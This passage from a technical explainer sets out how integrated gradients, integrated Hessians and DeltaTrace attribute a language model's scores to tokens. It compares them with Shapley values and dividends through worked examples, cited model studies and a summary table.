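The decompositions described so far use only scores measured with each factor either present or absent. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, also uses inputs in between. It moves all the tokens gradually from a baseline to their actual values and tracks how sensitive the score is to each one along the way. The amount of computation does not double with every added token, so the method is practical for long prompts. But it requires access to the model's internals, and it includes every joint effect in the scores of single tokens.

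### From gradients to token scores

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a vector of often several thousand numbers, or coordinates. The gradient gives, for every coordinate, the rate at which the score changes when that coordinate changes slightly. One forward run of the model followed by one backward run produces the whole gradient. To calculate integrated gradients, the investigator takes these steps:

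1. Choose a baseline embedding for each token, such as a vector of zeros or the embedding of a mask token.
2. Mark m evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline embeddings to the actual ones. All tokens move together.
3. Compute the gradient at each point, and average it over the points.
4. Multiply each coordinate's average gradient by its displacement, which is its actual value minus its baseline value.
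5. Add up the products within each token.

If F is the score as a function of the coordinates, x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline and α is the fraction of the distance covered, coordinate j receives:

IG(j) = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). This is the efficiency property, also called completeness. At any point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of each coordinate's gradient times its displacement. Integrating this rate from x′ to x gives the total change in the score.

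Averaging gradients at m points only approximates the integral, so the contributions add up to a slightly wrong total. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, note that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. For example, if the score is x₁x₂ and both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for x₁ equals their shared value α, which averages ½. Twenty points at 0.05, 0.10, ..., 1 give an average of 0.525, so the two contributions add up to 1.05 instead of 1. The investigator can always detect this error by comparing the total with the difference between the two measured scores, and can reduce it by adding points.

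Using 20 points requires 20 forward and 20 backward runs regardless of prompt length, although each run takes longer on a longer prompt. The number of points needed depends on how sharply the gradient changes along the line.

### Where the interactions go

The complementary, redundant and independent pairs, each with a full gain of 4, correspond to the formulas 4x₁x₂, 4(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) and 2x₁ + 2x₂. Integrated gradients assigns 2 to each member of the pair in all three cases, so, like an even split, it cannot distinguish between them.

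For these formulas, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree. They differ for the joint effect x₁x₂². Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, as Belahcen and Mussard's method does when it uses many small steps. When both inputs have reached α, the gradient is α² for x₁ and 2α² for x₂, and these average 1/3 and 2/3 as α goes from 0 to 1. In general, each input in a product receives a share proportional to its exponent. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2 because it uses only the four corners, where each input is either 0 or 1.

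The Shapley value is itself an average over paths, but these paths run along the edges between corners, changing one input at a time. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of path as separate from the choice of baseline and mention alternatives to the straight line, such as paths that adapt to the model. For a smooth score, every path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, so we cannot use completeness to determine which path is right.

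Points between the corners can reveal differences that masking misses. For example, one program from the discussion of dividends returns the larger input, and the other returns x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.9 and both baselines are 0, the two programs still have the same output under every masking, so both have Shapley values of 0.55 and 0.45. Integrated gradients gives the same values for the second program, but 1 and 0 for the first, because x₁ is larger than x₂ at every point on the path after the baseline.

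The attribution of 0 is correct in that x₂ never determines the output along this line. But x₂ alone would raise the model's score by 0.9. Someone using integrated gradients to find the evidence for an answer could therefore miss a second copy of a fact, even though that copy would have been almost enough by itself.

### When the diagonal gives the Shapley value

Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that integrating along the diagonal does give the Shapley value for one particular function, the multilinear extension of the game. Suppose each factor i is present with probability tᵢ, independently of the others. The extension is the expected score:

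E(t₁, …, tₙ) = Σ a(S) × (the product of tᵢ for every i in S), summed over every subset S

The product is the probability that every member of S is present.

Liu's agent study has three components: tool use (T), structured reasoning and reflection. The derivative of the extension with respect to T's probability, when all three probabilities equal t, is 0.237 − 0.194t + 0.174t². The coefficients are, in order, T's own dividend, the sum of its two pair dividends, and the triple's dividend. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives 0.237 − 0.097 + 0.058 = 0.198, which is T's Shapley value. In general, the two methods agree because every exponent in the extension is 1, so integrated gradients divides each dividend equally among its members, as the Shapley value does.

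A language model's score function differs from the multilinear extension of its corner scores. When every t is ½, the extension averages the scores of ordinary prompts, each with some factors present and others replaced. At the midpoint of the straight line, the model instead scores a single prompt in which every token is a vector halfway between its baseline and its actual embedding. For example, the function x₁x₂² has the extension t₁t₂, so at the midpoint the extension equals 1/4 and the function equals 1/8. Training does not push the two to agree, because it never includes these halfway vectors.

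### Adding tokens into factors

An investigator who wants the contribution of a whole document or instruction might add up its token scores. The sum can differ from that factor's Shapley value, even if the model behaves like the multilinear extension of its tokens.

Suppose the score rises by 1 only when both tokens of a name and a one-token verb are present, and that it equals the product of the three inputs as each varies between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Integrated gradients gives each token 1/3, so the name gets 2/3 and the verb 1/3. If the name and the verb are instead treated as two factors, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The product has the form x₁x₂², where x₁ is the verb and x₂ is the name, because the name's two tokens have the same value when they rise together.

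The sum equals the score that integrated gradients would give the name if a single variable moved all its coordinates from their baseline values to their actual values. Regrouping the same tokens therefore doesn't change the credit given to anything outside the group, whereas treating "raining" as one factor instead of two changes the Shapley values of "cats" and "dogs".

Integrated gradients over tokens can give a longer factor more credit merely for its length. If a joint effect behaved like a product and needed all 19 tokens of a sentence and a one-token instruction, the sentence would get 95 per cent of the credit. Most joint effects probably depend on only some of a sentence's tokens, but the totals don't show how many. To compare a document with an instruction as units, it is better to measure the score with each wholly present and wholly absent.

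### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, gives numbers to pairs by applying integrated gradients twice. The first application gives a contribution for input i. That contribution is itself a function of the inputs, so a second application divides it among all of them. For two different inputs, the result is:

Γ(i, j) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

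The second derivative measures how the sensitivity to one input changes as the other changes, so it is the gradient counterpart of the discrete derivative. Summing Γ(i, j) over every j, including j = i, gives the integrated gradient of i. The interaction between two tokens is the sum of Γ over all pairs of their coordinates.

The table adds Γ(1, 2) and Γ(2, 1) to give one number for the pair:

| Factors | Integrated gradients | Integrated Hessians: single terms | Integrated Hessians: pair | Dividends: single factors | Dividend: pair |
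|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | +2 | 0 and 0 | +4 |
| Redundant | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | −2 | 4 and 4 | −4 |
| Independent | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

Integrated Hessians distinguishes the three cases, but it assigns only half of each joint effect to the pair. Each complementary factor has a single term of 1 but no effect without the other, so a positive single term does not mean that the input would raise the score alone. The method also distributes joint effects of three or more inputs among the pair and single terms.

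The method requires second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in piecewise linear networks. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee replace the linear pieces with smooth curves. Many current language models already use smooth functions, so the larger obstacle is the amount of computation. Each second-derivative calculation gives the interactions of one token with all the others at one point, so a prompt of 100 tokens evaluated at 50 points would take 5,000 calculations. That is still far fewer than the 2^100 measurements needed to cover every subset of tokens.

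### Along the line in a language model

The straight line from the baseline to the input passes through vectors that do not correspond to any text. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) examined how this affects attributions for LLaMA-3.2 1B, using a zero baseline and 20 points along the line. In one example, where the model predicts that a person is "liberal", the gradient at the actual input picks out the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients gives disproportionate influence to the earliest tokens, which obscures "Columbia".

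The researchers then plotted the gradients at individual points on the line. Near the baseline, at an α of about 0.01, influence was highest for the first tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. At intermediate points, influence was often highest for function words such as "and". Gradients were also large near the baseline, so the points there dominated the average.

Liu and colleagues attribute the concentration on early tokens to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first few positions whatever they contain. Normalisation may contribute to the large gradients. Many models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before processing it, so a small change affects a short vector more than a long one.

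This diagnosis comes from one example, in which each token's score is the length of its vector of contributions rather than the usual sum. The length ignores signs, so a token with two contributions of +3 and −3 would score 4.2 instead of 0. These scores therefore don't satisfy completeness, and the usual sums could show a different pattern.

Their larger test covers six models and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories and one of translations from German. They replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. One competing method, input times gradient, uses only the gradient at the actual input, so comparing it with integrated gradients shows the effect of including gradients from the rest of the line between the baseline and the input.

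By this measure, integrated gradients was worse than input times gradient in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, within 0.01 in five, and better in one. The biggest difference was for Gemma-3 1B on the stories, where integrated gradients scored 0.69 and input times gradient 1.56, with higher numbers meaning a larger fall. Integrated gradients did better only for Gemma-3 4B on the translations, where it scored 1.34 and input times gradient 1.17. When the researchers replaced tokens with a padding token instead of zeros, integrated gradients was never ahead by more than 0.01. With a zero baseline, using 20 times as much computation brought almost no improvement in these models. The test compares rankings of tokens, so it does not show whether the signed sums are useful, and other baselines might do better.

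In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for neurons inside Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. Integrated gradients with ten backward passes did worse than RelP in almost all settings. RelP needs only one backward pass because it treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers.

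### A baseline that the model has learned

A different baseline could help, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that ordinary autoregressive models have no trained equivalent of a mask. The paper also objects to gradients in general, because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were removed. The two answers agree only if the score is close to linear between the original input and the input with the word removed.

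Integrated gradients partly answers the objection about tiny changes, because it follows the score all the way to the baseline. But this makes it depend on more unfamiliar inputs than a removal test does. Removing a word requires one sensible replacement, whereas the integral requires the model to respond sensibly at every point on the line between the input and the baseline. Even a trained mask solves only part of this problem, because the model has seen masked and visible tokens in training but not the vectors between them.

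Aswal and Hudelot used DiffuGPT-M, which has a trained mask and writes by filling in masked positions over many steps. They masked the prompt to obtain the baseline and drew the line between activations of an internal layer, not between embeddings. When the model had to decide whether "channel" has the same sense in two sentences, the word's two occurrences and the surrounding content words received the most credit. Aswal and Hudelot picked this example for its clarity.

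Their test on chains of facts is stronger evidence. Each question listed many facts, only some of which led to the answer. When the model answered correctly, the positive credit fell on the relevant chain more often than on randomly chosen facts. Aswal and Hudelot did not repeat the test with a zero baseline, so the test does not show how much of the success is due to the mask.

### Replacing gradients with finite differences

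DeltaTrace uses only the two runs that score a response, one with the original prompt and one with the masked prompt, and no points in between. Liang and colleagues compare the model's internal values in these two runs. For each operation, they calculate a secant slope, which is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Suppose an operation squares its input, which is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. The output rises from 1 to 9, so the secant slope is 8/2 = 4. The gradient at the original input is 6, which would predict a rise of 12 instead of 8.

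Many operations multiply two quantities that both change, as when attention multiplies weights by values. If the weight changes by ΔP and the value by ΔV, part of the output change is the product ΔP × ΔV, and DeltaTrace assigns half of it to the weight and half to the value. A backward pass then combines the slopes from the score to the embeddings. DeltaTrace multiplies these combined slopes by the embedding displacements and sums within each token to get signed scores. The scores add up to the measured difference in log-probability, without the error that integrated gradients has from using a limited number of points. The calculation takes two forward runs and one backward pass.

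A disadvantage is that the scores can depend on how the model organises its calculation. Suppose two networks both compute x₁x₂², and x₁ and x₂ both rise from 0 to 1. The first network squares x₂ and then multiplies by x₁, so equal splitting gives 1/2 to each input. The second multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then by x₂ again, so x₁ gets 1/4 and x₂ gets 3/4. Integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂ for both networks because it depends only on the function, a property called implementation invariance.

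Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. In one test, they masked the highest-ranked tokens in stages and rescored the same response, so a good ranking should make the score fall early. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on ten tasks. However, the test masked tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its baseline, so it would not reveal a poor choice of baseline.

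The team's retrieval tests provide more independent evidence, because the researchers knew which sentences contained the requested information. On one task, with two requested values hidden among distracting text, the top 10 per cent of tokens included 78 per cent of the marked evidence, compared with 53 per cent for FlashTrace, an earlier method for long responses. With eight requested values, the figures fell to 25 and 20 per cent. The seven methods tested did not include integrated gradients, so the study does not show directly that finite differences are better than gradients.

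### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that an attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to changes near the actual input.

An input's contribution under integrated gradients does not determine how the score responds to a small change in that input. Suppose the score depends on a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The scores x and 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so completeness gives x a contribution of 1 in each case. But at the actual value, a small increase in x raises the first score at a rate of 1 and lowers the second at the same rate.

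The same trick works with many inputs. Adding 2x(1 − x) to any score lowers its slope in x by 2 at the actual input. The added term is 0 at both ends, so the integrated gradients and Shapley values of every input stay the same. If both versions of the model are equally plausible, those values predict the direction of the change no better than a coin toss. DeltaTrace also fails on this example if the model calculates the extra term separately, because the term's secant slope is 0.

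Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The narrower statement is more useful because it leaves some methods outside the theorem. These include the gradient at the actual input and leave-one-out, neither of which is complete. The gradient directly measures the effect of small changes, and leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing one factor.

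Shapley values are similarly limited in showing the effect of removal, since they are the same for complementary and redundant pairs. The full list of dividends does show this effect, but it cannot predict the effect of a change the investigator never measured, such as a paraphrase.

Arora and colleagues propose learning an order of importance instead. They apply their method to a model's internal components. It repeatedly chooses a random number k, largely preserves the k components with the highest scores, and moves the others towards their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour as well as possible. The theorem does not apply, because only the order of the scores matters and the training optimises the task directly. On a benchmark for locating important components, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method.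 However, being exempt from the theorem does not guarantee that the method will work on other questions, and like integrated gradients, it ranks single components without identifying interactions.

### The methods side by side

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the methods explain different units and divide joint effects in different ways:

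| Method | Unit explained | Access needed | Model calls | Baseline | Treatment of interactions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | Every combination of factors | Scores | 2^n | Deletion, mask or neutral text | A separate number for each | High orders magnify noise |
| Shapley values | Single factors | Scores | 2^n, or a sample | Same as for dividends | Equal shares to all members | Opposite effects cancel out |
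| Shapley-style interaction indices | Combinations up to a chosen order | Scores | 2^n, or a sample | Same as for dividends | Larger effects pass to smaller combinations or are averaged over backgrounds | Sign depends on the weights given to backgrounds |
| SPEX and ProxySPEX | The largest combinations | Scores | Thousands to tens of thousands | Same as for dividends | Names the combinations it finds | Misses effects that are not sparse or hierarchical |
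| Integrated gradients | Coordinates, summed into tokens | Embeddings and gradients | One forward and one backward run per point, often 20 or more | Reference embedding | Shares depend on the path, with no combinations named | Unfamiliar vectors dominate the average |
| Integrated Hessians | Pairs of coordinates, summed into pairs of tokens | Embeddings and second derivatives | Points × tokens | Reference embedding | A number for each pair | Part of a joint effect appears in single terms |
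| DeltaTrace | Tokens | All internal operations | Two forward runs and one backward pass | End-of-sequence tokens | Split at each operation, with no combinations named | Shares depend on how the model orders its operations |
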